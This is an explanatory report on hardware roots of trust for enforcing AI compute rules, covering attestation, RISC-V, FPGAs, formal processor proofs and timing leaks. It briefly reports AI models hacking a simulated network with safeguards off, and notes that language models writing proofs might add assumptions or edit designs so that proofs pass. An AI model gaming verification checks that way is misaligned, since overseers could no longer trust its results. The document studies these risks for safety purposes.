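# Hardware-rooted trust for AI systems with RISC-V and FPGAs: what formal verification of processors can and cannot guarantee

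## Background: roots of trust, open processors, FPGAs and what a proof covers

Hardware-rooted trust is a computer security approach that bases claims about a machine on a small piece of hardware that the machine's software cannot alter. AI governance researchers have proposed using it to enforce rules on training and on inference, the use of a trained model. Both run mostly on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Two technologies recur in the proposals because they let outsiders inspect a design: RISC-V, an open definition of the instructions a processor must execute, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. Inspection can miss things, so some designers also offer mathematical proofs about their hardware. A proof's value depends on its specification, its assumptions, and how much of the path from a written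 rule to a running machine it covers.

### An operator that controls its own software

Suppose a company promises a regulator that the accelerators in its data centre run only approved jobs. It adds a software check that starts a job only if the job is on an approved list. But the company also controls all the other software on those machines, so one of its engineers can delete the check, write code that reaches the accelerator without going through it, or edit the list. The logs are weak evidence because the same software writes them.

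*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) works through a small version of this problem. To start a job, the processor writes twelve values into the accelerator's registers, which are small storage slots. The values give the addresses of the inputs, the weights and the output, the sizes of the matrices, some control settings and, last, a start bit. The accelerator then runs whatever job the registers describe. Ordinary access control blocks unauthorized software, but here the software that might cheat is authorized to write those registers. A useful check therefore has to examine the job itself and run where this software cannot reach it.

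The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Yet Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' self-reported figures to regulate AI computing, with no independent technical means of checking them. Nvidia's H100 accelerator counts its own operations, but Ansari rates its counters the weakest of three metering designs against someone determined to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) can access them.

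The difficulty is worse between rival states, since full transparency would reveal secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem by proposing FlexHEG, which would seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an auditable chip that monitors the accelerator and checks or enforces rules on its use.

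An honest operator can also lose control of its software. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

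### Roots of trust, secure boot and attestation

A root of trust is the small component that must behave correctly for the rest of a system to be secure. The US standards agency NIST publishes two definitions under *roots of trust*. One describes highly reliable components that perform critical security functions and must be secure by design. The other is just "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The second is more realistic, because a component becomes a root of trust when other things depend on it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

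Secure boot is the most common use of a root of trust. When a processor powers on, it first runs code that was fixed in read-only memory (ROM) at the factory. This code checks the digital signature on the next program, the bootloader. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, and changing a single bit of the program invalidates the signature. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system's kernel in the same way. Otherwise, start-up stops.

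Whom secure boot protects depends on who holds the private key. If the data-centre company in the example holds it, secure boot protects the company from outsiders but does not help the regulator, because the company can sign a version of its software that omits the check.

For the regulator, the hardware can provide attestation, a signed statement of what code or configuration it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party, which acts on the result. In the document's example, the ROM measures the bootloader before it starts, typically by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the code. The bootloader then measures the kernel. The ROM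 code signs the bootloader's measurement or stores it out of reach so that the bootloader cannot alter it. The regulator gets a list of fingerprints and can check whether the approved version of the software is among them.

Many processors combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the chip meant to protect code and data from the rest of the system, including the operating system. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases the key to a machine-learning model only after a protected environment on the customer's device has attested. In that case the customer may be an attacker, as the operator may be in the example of the approved jobs.

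Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is good, so a program with a serious bug still has a valid fingerprint. No earlier layer measures the ROM, so Birkholz and colleagues have an "endorser", in practice usually the manufacturer, vouch for it. A regulator who does not want to take the manufacturer's word needs another reason to believe that the processor and its ROM behave as described.

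### From an instruction to a chip

An instruction set architecture (ISA) defines the instructions a processor must carry out and what each one does. In the basic 32-bit RISC-V set, for instance, the instruction "add" takes two 32-bit numbers from registers, adds them, drops any carry beyond the 32nd bit and stores the result. The ISA does not specify how a processor does this or how long it takes.

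Those choices belong to the microarchitecture, a processor's internal design for carrying out its ISA. It includes the pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, and the caches, which keep recently used data available for fast access. Two processors with the same ISA can differ in nearly everything else. The microarchitecture can also leak information through side channels, meaning timing, power use or other behaviour outside the ISA. A processor can therefore return the right answer to every instruction and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes.

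Engineers write the microarchitecture as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL describes what the circuit stores and how the stored values change at each clock tick. Design tools turn this code into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. An addition that can take one line of RTL might become a row of 32 small adders in the netlist, each made of a few gates. For an ordinary chip, a factory then turns the netlist into a physical layout of transistors and metal.

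Much of an FPGA's logic consists of lookup tables, tiny memories that each store the output of a logic function for every combination of inputs. A six-input table holds 64 bits, and an engineer can make it compute any six-input function by changing those bits. A file called the bitstream fills the tables and sets the connections between them. El-Hadedy's device, a modest FPGA, has 53,200 lookup tables. An auditor can build a bitstream from published source code and load it without ordering a new chip, but still has to trust the FPGA itself.

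### Open instruction set, open core, verified core

The RISC-V ISA is open in that anyone may implement it without a fee. RISC-V International, the non-profit that maintains it, states that the ISA alone "is not an implementation". A company that builds a RISC-V processor may keep its source code closed. A buyer who knows only that a chip is RISC-V therefore knows which instructions it should execute, but not how it was built.

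An open core is a processor design whose RTL anyone can read. This is what an auditor needs, but it may not be enough to rebuild the chip. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Open Source Processors* points out that a core's Verilog can be public while many of the tools, models and scripts around it remain proprietary.

A core is verified when somebody has proved that its RTL meets a specification. Neither kind of openness provides such a proof. A verified core can be closed, but outsiders must then take the proof on trust. A regulator gets most of the value of verification when the RTL, the specification and the proof are all open, so that it can rerun the proof itself. CHERIoT-Ibex, a small RISC-V core with added memory protection, is open and has been the subject of such proofs.

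A flaw in T-Head's XuanTie C910 processor illustrates the gap. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) reports that the flaw gave attackers full read and write access to physical memory, bypassing the mechanism that separates one program's memory from another's. Users could prevent the attack only by disabling the processor's vector extension, a set of instructions that operate on many numbers at once.

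RISC-V is modular. *RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, frozen base of integer instructions to which designers add standard extensions, such as those for multiplication or vectors, and custom instructions. The small base leaves less to verify, but the official specification doesn't cover custom instructions, so their designers must specify them before anyone can prove anything about them. Machine learning is one of the fields where custom instructions are most popular.

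### What a proof covers that testing does not

Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that a design meets a written specification for all inputs allowed by stated assumptions. The proof covers a model of the design, normally the RTL translated into logic. A lock that protects a key inside a chip is small enough to verify by hand.

The lock has two states, which a single bit L records: 0 for open and 1 for locked. A register K holds a 128-bit key. At each clock tick the circuit receives three control bits, r (reset), s (set the lock) and w (write), together with 128 bits of data, d. Two rules give the next values, L′ and K′:

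- If r = 1, then L′ = 0 and K′ = 0.
- If r = 0, then L′ = 1 when L = 1 or s = 1, and otherwise L′ = 0; K′ = d when w = 1 and L = 0, and otherwise K′ = K.

The specification is that a locked key does not change unless somebody resets the circuit. In symbols, if L = 1 and r = 0, then L′ = 1 and K′ = K.

A tester could lock the circuit, attempt some writes and check whether the key changed. But the state and inputs together have 260 bits, so a single tick has 2^260 cases, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. We can instead prove by induction that a locked circuit keeps its key until a reset. If L = 1 and r = 0, the second rule gives L′ = 1, because L is already 1, and K′ = K, because a write takes effect only when L = 0. The circuit is therefore still locked with the same key after the tick, and the same reasoning applies to every later tick until a reset. The proof does not depend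 on the values of s, w, d or K, so it holds for all of them.

Now suppose a designer adds a debugging input, t, that lets writes through while the lock is closed. Every test that leaves t at 0 still passes. A verification tool checks both values of t, so the proof fails and the tool prints a counterexample in which the lock is closed, there is no reset, w = 1, t = 1, and the data differ from the key.

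A lock that satisfies its specification can still be useless or insecure. A circuit that ignored every write, even when open, would satisfy the specification, so a careful engineer adds a second property, that an open lock accepts a key. Neither property covers reading, so both proofs would still hold if a wire from K to an output pin exposed the key. The theorem also assumes r = 0, so anyone who controls the reset line can open the lock. In the model, bits change only by the two rules, but on a real chip a well-timed voltage pulse might flip L from 1 to 0.

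El-Hadedy's system has this kind of lock and also depends on reset, since its guarantees hold only if untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA. In hardware tests, its protective circuit received 14,700 altered or repeated jobs and released none. If the attempts were independent, the result for the 12,600 altered jobs would put the chance of a release at no more than about 0.024% per attempt, with 95% confidence. They were not strictly independent, because the campaign repeated positions, samples and kinds of change, and El-Hadedy cautions that the figure is not a real attacker's probability of success. The accompanying proof covers all inputs to the part of the circuit that releases jobs, including a write that arrives during the few microseconds when the circuit is busy, which is hard to produce on demand in a test.

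### The chain of layers

A rule about AI must pass through many descriptions and objects before it constrains anything. The table lists them in order and gives the usual way to compare each with the one before it.

| Layer | What it consists of | Usual check against the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A sentence such as "only approved jobs run" | None; the chain starts here |
| ISA specification | The exact meaning of each instruction | Human judgement that the processor and its firmware, if they follow it, can carry out the rule |
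| RTL | The circuit's source code | Testing and formal verification |
| Netlist or bitstream | Gates and wires, or an FPGA's configuration | Equivalence checking, a proof that both versions compute the same thing |
| Manufactured chip | Silicon and metal | Electrical tests and microscopy |
| Board and enclosure | The chip with its memory, power supply and casing | Physical examination and tamper protection |
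| Data centre | All the machines and the links between them | Inventories and site visits |
| AI workload | The training or inference that takes place | Attestation and records of the computation |

A proof usually relates two adjacent layers. The best-known kind of processor proof relates the ISA specification to the RTL and establishes functional correctness, meaning that the processor gives the results the specification prescribes. For RISC-V, the specification can come from the official reference model, which is written in Sail, a language for defining instruction sets. If the specification is wrong, RTL that is proved to match it will have the same mistake. If a design tool mistranslates the RTL, the proof still holds for the RTL but may not hold for the resulting circuit.

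Below the netlist, a different kind of evidence is needed, because a proof can only be about a description of a chip, not the physical chip itself. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit made during design or manufacture, can be inserted at the factory after every proof has succeeded. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also disables the device or erases its keys. The rule in the first row is about the workload in the last row, so a regulator needs some evidence for every step between them.

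Software proofs show how assumptions move along such a chain. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, follows its abstract specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. The project later added a proof from the C code to the binary, the machine code that runs, which removed the assumption about the compiler on supported processors. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the remaining assumptions include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. A proof about the processor can replace part of the assumption that the hardware works as modelled, but not the assumption about tampering.

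## Proofs that a RISC-V processor obeys its instruction set

Computer-checked proofs can now establish most of the correspondence between a small RISC-V processor's RTL and its ISA specification. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proved that Microsoft's CHERIoT-Ibex core makes the same sequence of memory reads and writes as its Sail specification, however long it runs, provided that both start in the same state. They found around 30 bugs, some of which would have let a program exceed the memory rights the hardware was supposed to enforce.

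### Turning the specification into a circuit

A Sail specification is a program that describes, for each instruction, which registers to read, what to compute and what to update. According to Ploix and colleagues, RISC-V International chose the Sail model as its official reference in 2020. But commercial verification tools read hardware languages such as SystemVerilog, so verifiers used to translate the specification by hand. Gao (2021), working with Tom Melham at Oxford, did this for CHERI-Flute, a 64-bit core with a five-stage pipeline. Because the work was so laborious, the proof covered only executions that succeed and left out the more than a dozen ways an instruction can fail.

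For CHERIoT-Ibex, Alasdair Armstrong at Cambridge led the development of a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog. It produces a circuit with no storage of its own that computes Spec(a, i), the architectural state after one instruction. Here a is the architectural state before the instruction, meaning the contents of all the registers that the ISA defines, and i is the instruction together with any interrupts and any data that memory will return. The main difficulty was that Sail lets the width of a number depend on values known only when the program runs, whereas a circuit has a fixed number of wires. The resulting circuit is large, and Melham (2024) put the time to load it into the verification tool at about 20 minutes.

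Nobody has proved the compiler correct, but the team ran the existing Sail tests on its output and found few translation errors. They also edited the specification, because in a few places the Sail model requires behaviour that the English manual only permits. After a breakpoint instruction, for example, the manual allows one register to hold either zero or the address of the instruction, but the Sail model requires the address. Ploix and colleagues therefore say that their theorem is about their own version of the specification, and an auditor would have to read the differences.

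### Comparing states at instruction boundaries

The specification finishes an instruction in one step, while the processor spreads it over several clock cycles and works on other instructions at the same time. Suppose an "add" has computed a new value for register 5 but has not yet written it there. The next instruction needs that value, so the pipeline forwards it along a separate path. The processor's register 5 still holds the old value, so a direct comparison with the specification would fail even though the processor is working correctly.

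An abstraction function, abs, solves this problem by mapping the core's complete internal state to the architectural state that the next instruction will use. In the example, abs returns the forwarded value for register 5.

The verifiers also need to fix the moments of comparison. They added a signal that is on whenever an instruction moves from the execute stage to the writeback stage, where results enter the registers, or whenever the core handles an interrupt. Let s be the sequence of internal states, one per clock tick, and let en(s)_n be the state when the signal is on for the nth time, counting from zero. On the specification's side, a_0 is the starting state and a_(n+1) = Spec(a_n, i_n). The central property is then

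abs(en(s)_n) = a_n for every n ≥ 0.

The proof is by induction on n. Suppose the equation holds for some n. At that tick, extra verification logic feeds abs(en(s)_n) into Spec and stores the result. Since the input equals a_n, the stored result is a_(n+1). The tool has separately proved, on the RTL, that the next time the signal is on, abs of the core's state equals the stored result. So the equation also holds for n + 1. According to the slides of a talk, *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*, the researchers also checked this argument in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof assumes the equation for n = 0, which says that the core and the specification start in matching states. Ploix and colleagues label this assumption "as of yet unproven".

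The stored result travels beside the instruction in a set of registers called a pipeline follower, so the tool can check each update against the specification as it happens. The follower stalls and flushes on the processor's own control signals, which makes it simple to build but could hide a bug in those signals. A core that lost an instruction might also lose the matching specification result. Requiring each new starting state to equal the previous stored result prevents such bugs from going unnoticed.

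### k-induction and helper invariants

All these properties have to hold at every clock tick, and most of the proofs use k-induction. A small counter shows how it works.

Let c be a three-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one at each tick, except that 5 is followed by 0. It is never 7, since it only takes the values 0 to 5, but ordinary induction can't prove this. The tool may assume only that c is not 7 now, so it has to consider c = 6, which is followed by 7. The state c = 6 is called a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the property but leads to a violation, even though it can never occur.

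k-induction assumes the property for k ticks in a row before proving it for the next one, and separately checks the first k ticks after reset. With k = 2, the tool searches for two consecutive values other than 7, followed by 7. The second of these would have to be 6, but no value leads to 6. So no such sequence exists. The first two values after reset are 0 and 1, and the proof is complete.

Adding a pause input that keeps c unchanged for a tick makes the sequence 6, 6, 7 possible, so the proof with k = 2 fails. Any larger k fails too, because the sequence can start with k sixes. Ordinary induction can instead prove the stronger property that c is at most 5. If c ≤ 5, a pause leaves it unchanged, and otherwise 5 goes to 0 and a smaller value rises to at most 5. It follows that c is never 7. Engineers call such an extra property a helper invariant.

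Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, state the general rule that if a design can loop among unreachable states and then step to a violation, no value of k in k-induction removes the false alarm. The proof then needs either a helper invariant that rules out the loop or a restriction to sequences without repeated states. The restriction takes more computation as k grows.

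Pipelines often pause. CHERIoT-Ibex, for example, holds much of its state while it waits for memory. Ploix and colleagues found nearly all their invariants by hand. They read the counterexamples from failed proofs, worked out why the state in each one could not occur, and wrote that reason as a new property to prove.

### Bounded and unbounded proofs

Many verification projects stop at a bounded proof. The tool checks all inputs for d ticks after reset and finds no violation, but there may still be one at tick d + 1. A lock that opened by itself after 1,000 ticks would pass a bounded check of 100. This is a serious limitation for a processor that has to resist its own operator, because the operator can run a program for as long as it likes.

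The open-source framework riscv-formal made instruction-level checks easy to reuse. It defines an interface through which a core outputs each instruction, its place in the program order, and its effects, such as the registers it used. Because the checks use this interface, they work on cores with quite different pipelines. Hoover and Hadnagy (2018), in *Formally Verifying WARP-V, an Open-Source TL-Verilog RISC-V Core Generator*, connected their core to it with 59 lines of code. They had first got the core running with a single 11-instruction test program, and they did all the remaining verification with riscv-formal.

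Running such checks without a bound on the number of clock cycles is harder. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran three conventional proof engines on 222 riscv-formal checks for three small cores, with a limit of five hours per check. Together the engines proved 146 of them.

At Arm, Alastair Reid and colleagues developed ISA-Formal, which compiled Arm's specification language to SystemVerilog years before the Sail compiler existed. According to an abstract reproduced by Ploix (2026) in *COSMIC Formal Verification*, ISA-Formal was used on eight Arm processors, from three-stage microcontrollers to out-of-order designs, and in all of them it found bugs that simulation would have had trouble finding. But its proofs were bounded, and they left out exceptions and the memory management unit, which translates and protects addresses. Arm was able to apply the method to much larger processors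 by accepting this weaker guarantee. That is sensible for a company that wants to find bugs before a chip ships, but it gives an outside regulator less to rely on.

### What CHERIoT-Ibex is supposed to protect

CHERIoT-Ibex is a version of Ibex, a 32-bit open-source core maintained by the non-profit lowRISC. Microsoft added CHERI, a memory-protection system. In an ordinary processor, a memory address is a plain number that a bug or an attack can change to point anywhere. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which combines the address with bounds, permissions (such as reading, writing or executing) and a one-bit tag that shows whether the capability is valid. Software cannot forge the tag. The hardware checks the tag, bounds and permissions whenever a program uses the capability to access memory.

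A program can only make a new capability from one it already has, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the old. CHERI's security depends on this property, called monotonicity. In a root of trust, it could prevent the code that reads untrusted messages from accessing the memory that holds the signing key.

To save space, a CHERIoT capability stores its address in full but only nine bits of each bound, with an exponent that scales them. The hardware works out the missing upper bits from the address. For example, if the exponent is zero, the lower field is 0, the upper field is 32 and the address is 4112, the address lies in the 512-byte block that begins at 4096, so the capability covers the bytes from 4096 up to, but not including, 4128. If only the address changed, to 4624, the same fields would decode to 4608 and 4640, and the capability would cover different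 memory. Whenever an address changes, the core therefore has to perform a representability check, which tests whether the bounds have stayed the same, and clear the tag if they haven't.

Decoding the bounds is slow, so CHERIoT-Ibex keeps two small precomputed correction values next to each capability. These values are not in the Sail specification, and the proof needs an invariant that they are correct for every capability in the core. This invariant was hard to prove with the tool all at once, so Ploix and colleagues split the proof by block. They showed that each block of the core starts with correct values and that, if it receives correct capabilities, it stores and passes on only correct ones. The whole invariant then took around two minutes to prove.

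### The eight parts of the proof

The full argument has eight parts. Most of them depend on parts further down the table.

| Part | What it establishes | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decomposition | Instruction fetch and the execution pipeline can have separate proofs | – |
| 2. Observational correctness | The pipeline's memory reads and writes match those of the specification forever | 3, 5, 6 |
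| 3. State matching | abs(en(s)_n) = a_n | 4 |
| 4. Continuity | Architectural state does not change between one instruction and the next | 7, 8 |
| 5. Memory properties | Each instruction makes the right number of memory requests, with the right addresses and data | 7, 8 |
| 6. Liveness | The comparison signal always comes on again | Limits on how long memory and interrupts take |
| 7. Instruction correctness | Each type of instruction, including illegal ones, changes the state as Sail prescribes | 8 |
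| 8. Invariants | States that cause false alarms cannot occur | – |

The theorem would guarantee little without liveness, because the comparison signal could stay off forever and the core could then do anything without being checked again.

The step from state matching to observational correctness addresses a weakness in abs, a handwritten function that reads signals deep inside the core. A mistake in abs could make two different states look equal. The final theorem instead compares the signals at the core's memory ports, whose meanings are documented. This comparison still depends on some human judgement, because the verifiers wrote by hand the code that matches one instruction's inputs and outputs to the port signals over several ticks. They count this code as part of the statement that a reader has to accept.

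The result for instruction fetch is weaker because the Sail model has no counterpart to the fetch buffer. Ploix and colleagues proved that an instruction leaves the buffer with the same address it had when it entered.

### The bugs

Almost all of the roughly 30 bugs were in the capability extensions. The design was still at an early stage, and Ploix and colleagues have no doubt that intensive simulation would have exposed some of the bugs. In their introduction they count four bugs that broke monotonicity; in their detailed account they describe five flaws that gave software too much access.

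One was an overflow in the bounds check for loads and stores. An access of w bytes at address a uses the bytes from a to a + w − 1, so it must satisfy a + w ≤ t, where t is the first address above the capability's range. The circuit rearranged this as a ≤ t − w. This works for t = 4128 and w = 4, where the limit is 4124. For t = 0 and w = 4, the limit should be −4, which no address satisfies. But unsigned 32-bit arithmetic has no negative numbers, so 0 − 4 wraps round to 2^32 − 4. A four-byte access at address 100 then passes the check, even though 100 + 4 is greater than 0.

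Ploix and colleagues print the inequality as the condition under which an access fails. Under that condition, the wrapped check would refuse almost every address, which would be a nuisance rather than a security hole. But they report that the bug allowed accesses outside the range, which is consistent only with the reverse inequality. The fix took several attempts.

Another flaw arose when a particular bit was set in an instruction that loads a capability. The core correctly treated the instruction as illegal and raised an exception, but it still sent the load to memory. If the reply arrived just as another instruction was finishing, the core merged the two addresses with a bitwise OR and saved the result. The saved capability had a new address that had not been checked for representability, so its bounds could move, as in the example with 4112 and 4624. Few test programs would combine an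 illegal instruction, a slow reply and a second instruction with exactly the right timing. The failed proof of the invariant about correction values led directly to the flaw.

A similar flaw involved interrupts. When a program branched to an address outside its bounds, the core raised an exception only after memory had replied. If an interrupt came first, the core saved the out-of-range address without a representability check. The designers had believed that instruction fetch already handled such addresses, but the tool showed that it did not.

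The remaining two were simpler. The instruction that narrows a capability's bounds cleared the tag if the new upper bound was too high, but not if the new lower bound was too low. And because of an error in the core's compressed encoding of permissions, removing one permission could leave the capability with more permissions than before.

The team also applied the method to ordinary Ibex, which lacks capabilities but has physical memory protection, a set of registers that determine which memory regions code may use. After one of the instructions that can change these registers, which clears selected bits, the core did not flush its pipeline, so it checked the next instruction against the old rules. Ploix and colleagues do not consider this a significant vulnerability. The bug is still informative because Ibex had already been tested extensively and is the main processor in the OpenTitan root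 of trust, according to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025).

### What the theorem leaves out

The largest omission is multiplication and division. The team did not try to complete the proofs for these operations, because multipliers are notoriously hard to verify with this type of tool. Software that checks a public-key signature multiplies very large numbers, so secure boot on this core could depend on circuitry that the theorem does not cover. The Oxford laboratory OX-FV listed multiplication and division for CHERIoT-Ibex among its research areas for summer 2026.

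The proof also assumes that the processor never enters debug mode, so it does not cover an attacker who can reach the debug port. It assumes that the memory bus never reports an error. It leaves out some control registers, often because the specification does not describe them fully. These include the performance counters, so the proof would not support a scheme that used them to measure how much work a machine had done. The proof also excludes the optional bit-manipulation instructions, and a different group has since found a bug that affects some of them.

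Other assumptions concern the core's surroundings. One is that memory grants and answers each request within 10 ticks, though the real protocol sets no limit. Ploix and colleagues argue that their time limits are long enough to include any sequence of events that could lead to a stall. Another is that any capability arriving from memory with its tag set is well formed. The core itself writes only well-formed capabilities, but a second core or a faulty device with direct access to memory could violate this assumption.

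CHERIoT-Ibex sometimes clears a tag that the specification would keep. The theorem therefore compares it with a slightly stricter version of the specification. Clearing the tag could make a legitimate program fail, but it can't give a program extra access.

lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* argues that if the core always performs the same memory operations as the specification, then any security property of RISC-V also holds for Ibex, with exceptions it describes as relatively minor. The argument is sound for properties that the ISA can express, such as which addresses a program may write. It does not extend to timing, and researchers have found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex that no proof of this kind could reveal.

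lowRISC's version of the proof runs entirely on free, open-source tools, whereas the original used Jasper, a commercial product from Cadence. A regulator could therefore rerun it without buying a licence.

### Larger and out-of-order cores

CHERIoT-Ibex is a very small processor, with a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor, virtual memory or cache. Each missing feature would add internal states, and somebody would have to find invariants for them. A core of this size can serve as a root of trust and perhaps as a simple guarantee processor, but it could not run the operating system of a server full of accelerators.

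The next step up is CVA6, an open-source core that can run Linux. OX-FV's research areas for 2026 include "complete specification compliance" of a CHERI version of CVA6 with Sail, which suggests that the proof was not yet finished.

Fast processors raise a more basic problem because they execute instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready. Suppose locations x and y both hold 0, and one core stores 1 in x and then 1 in y. A second core that is programmed to load y and then x can read 1 from y but 0 from x, even though x was written first, because it may have carried out its load of x early, before either store. RISC-V permits this, but it does not permit a core that loads the same location twice to read the new value first and the old value second. With several cores, the specification therefore allows a range of outcomes, and a single equation between the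 core's state and the next prescribed state is no longer enough.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, proved that a system of out-of-order RISC-V cores produces only outcomes that the RISC-V memory rules allow. The theorem covers any number of cores, any program and any size of internal buffer. They simplified the proof by introducing an imaginary core that executes one instruction at a time. They showed that each out-of-order core behaves like the imaginary one, and then that several imaginary cores sharing a memory obey the rules.

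Lee and Kang's processor is not a commercial design. It lacks register renaming, which lets a processor reuse register names without waiting, and superscalar execution, which handles several instructions per clock cycle. It does not support loads and stores of less than a full word. The theorem uses an abstract model of memory without caches. Lee and Kang generated both the hardware and the model for the proof from one source and tested the hardware with the official RISC-V tests, but they did not prove that the hardware and the model are equivalent.

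Lee and Kang's survey of earlier work includes proofs of single out-of-order cores and of more abstract multiprocessors. For BOOM, an open-source out-of-order RISC-V core, other researchers verified ordering properties of the load-store queue, which tracks memory accesses, but only for one queue size. The survey includes no proof of a complete out-of-order RISC-V core together with its caches. These results are far from covering a processor like T-Head's C910, whose GhostWrite flaw exposed all of physical memory.

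### Proofs written by AI

Finding invariants takes most of the labour in these proofs. The slides on Ibex and related cores describe about three years of work. Language models suit this task because a proof engine can check the invariants they suggest. A false invariant fails its own proof, so it wastes time but cannot make a wrong theorem pass. The danger is that a model might change the problem, for example by adding an assumption or editing the design. Su and colleagues counted any run that did so as a failure. Ding and colleagues attached the model's invariants to a fresh copy of the original design and checked them for added assumptions.

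A circuit from Su and colleagues shows how a language model can help with a proof. It adds three numbers in two different orders and stores intermediate results in four registers, r1 to r4. The two totals should be equal two clock ticks after the inputs arrive. The invariant that proves this is r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which a person or a language model can find by reading the source code. A standard proof engine works with individual bits, and the number of logical clauses it needs to express this equation grows exponentially with register width.

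Their system, with ChatGPT-5.2 proposing invariants, proved 43 of the 76 riscv-formal checks that the conventional engines had left open. Most took between 14 minutes and a little over four hours, though the check for one branch instruction needed six attempts and ran past the time limit. These proofs completed the full set of checks for two small cores, NERV and PicoRV32. But the framework replaces multiplication and division with simple bitwise operations, so the proofs for those instructions cover the surrounding logic but not the arithmetic itself. The system ran out of time on the real operations on PicoRV32. It also failed on all 33 open checks for a third core, SERV, which processes one bit at a time and can need dozens of ticks for one addition.

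Ding and colleagues report the largest test, with 587 properties from 13 families of designs, including commercial GPU and CPU components. Their system searches for the loops of unreachable states that defeat k-induction and shows them to a language model. Using GPT-6.1-sol, it proved 80.5% of the properties, averaged over the families. The same model in an ordinary coding tool proved 36.4%, and Jasper alone proved 3.2%. A task took 88 minutes on average. For ten commercial tasks that the system solved completely, Jasper could check the finished proofs in 1.6 to 21 minutes. Without the invariants from those proofs, Jasper had proved none of the ten after 12 hours.

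The gain was much smaller on CVA6, where the system proved 57.1% of 63 properties and the ordinary coding tool proved 53.2%. Human experts wrote or reviewed the properties, which describe the behaviour of individual blocks, such as the order in which data leaves a buffer. Proving them all would not establish that a processor obeys its ISA. Ding and colleagues say they do not claim to have automated the final approval of a design, which would also require a complete set of properties.

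*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes an earlier project in which GPT-4 proposed invariants for several RISC-V processors and conventional engines checked them. Lee and Kang had AI agents write most of the proof of their out-of-order multiprocessor. The agents also found a mistake in one of the intermediate specifications. But when Lee and Kang added atomic instructions, which read and write memory in one indivisible step, the agents put the write at the wrong point in the order of memory events, and a human had to suggest the right treatment.

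The clearest cost figure comes from software verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes proofs about xv6, a small teaching operating system, based on the Sail model of RISC-V. AI agents worked for 1,272 hours of elapsed time, and their subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rental of several cloud machines. People still sent the agents 6,058 prompts, some of which specified which abstractions to use.

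*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions took a chip design containing a RISC-V processor from an empty repository to submission for manufacture in five weeks. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. But the proofs cover only part of the chip. The version submitted in August 2026 had 902 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, and 288 of them, in arithmetic and data-transfer blocks, came from descriptions that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the RISC-V core itself as ordinary RTL, with no proof that it obeys the ISA.

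## Proofs that a processor does not leak secrets

The proof that CHERIoT-Ibex follows its ISA specification checks the order of memory reads and writes but not the clock cycles in which they happen, so it cannot rule out a leak through timing. To prove that a processor keeps secrets, verifiers need a property that compares two runs of the same program. They have proved versions of this property for several small RISC-V cores, and one attempt at such a proof exposed a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex.

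### One cache line and one secret bit

Suppose a processor has a cache that holds one 32-byte line. A load takes 3 clock cycles if its data is in the cache (a hit) and 4 if it is not (a miss). These timings are from a one-line cache that Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) added to the Ibex core in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*. Line A covers addresses 0 to 31 and line B covers 32 to 63. The cache starts empty. A program has a secret bit s and loads twice into register 5, first from address 32 × s and then from address 0.

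The second load overwrites the first, so register 5 ends up with the contents of address 0 whatever s is. The time taken depends on s:

| Secret bit s | First load | Second load | Total cycles with the cache | Total cycles without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Line A, miss, 4 cycles | Line A, hit, 3 cycles | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | Line B, miss, 4 cycles | Line A, miss, 4 cycles | 8 | 8 |

The last column is for a processor that has no cache and needs 4 cycles for every load. Both processors obey the ISA and leave the same value in register 5, but anyone who can time the program on the first one learns s.

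Let O(p, k) be everything an observer records, tick by tick, when the processor starts with public data p (including the program) and secret data k. The processor keeps the secret if

O(p, k) = O(p, k′) for all p, k and k′.

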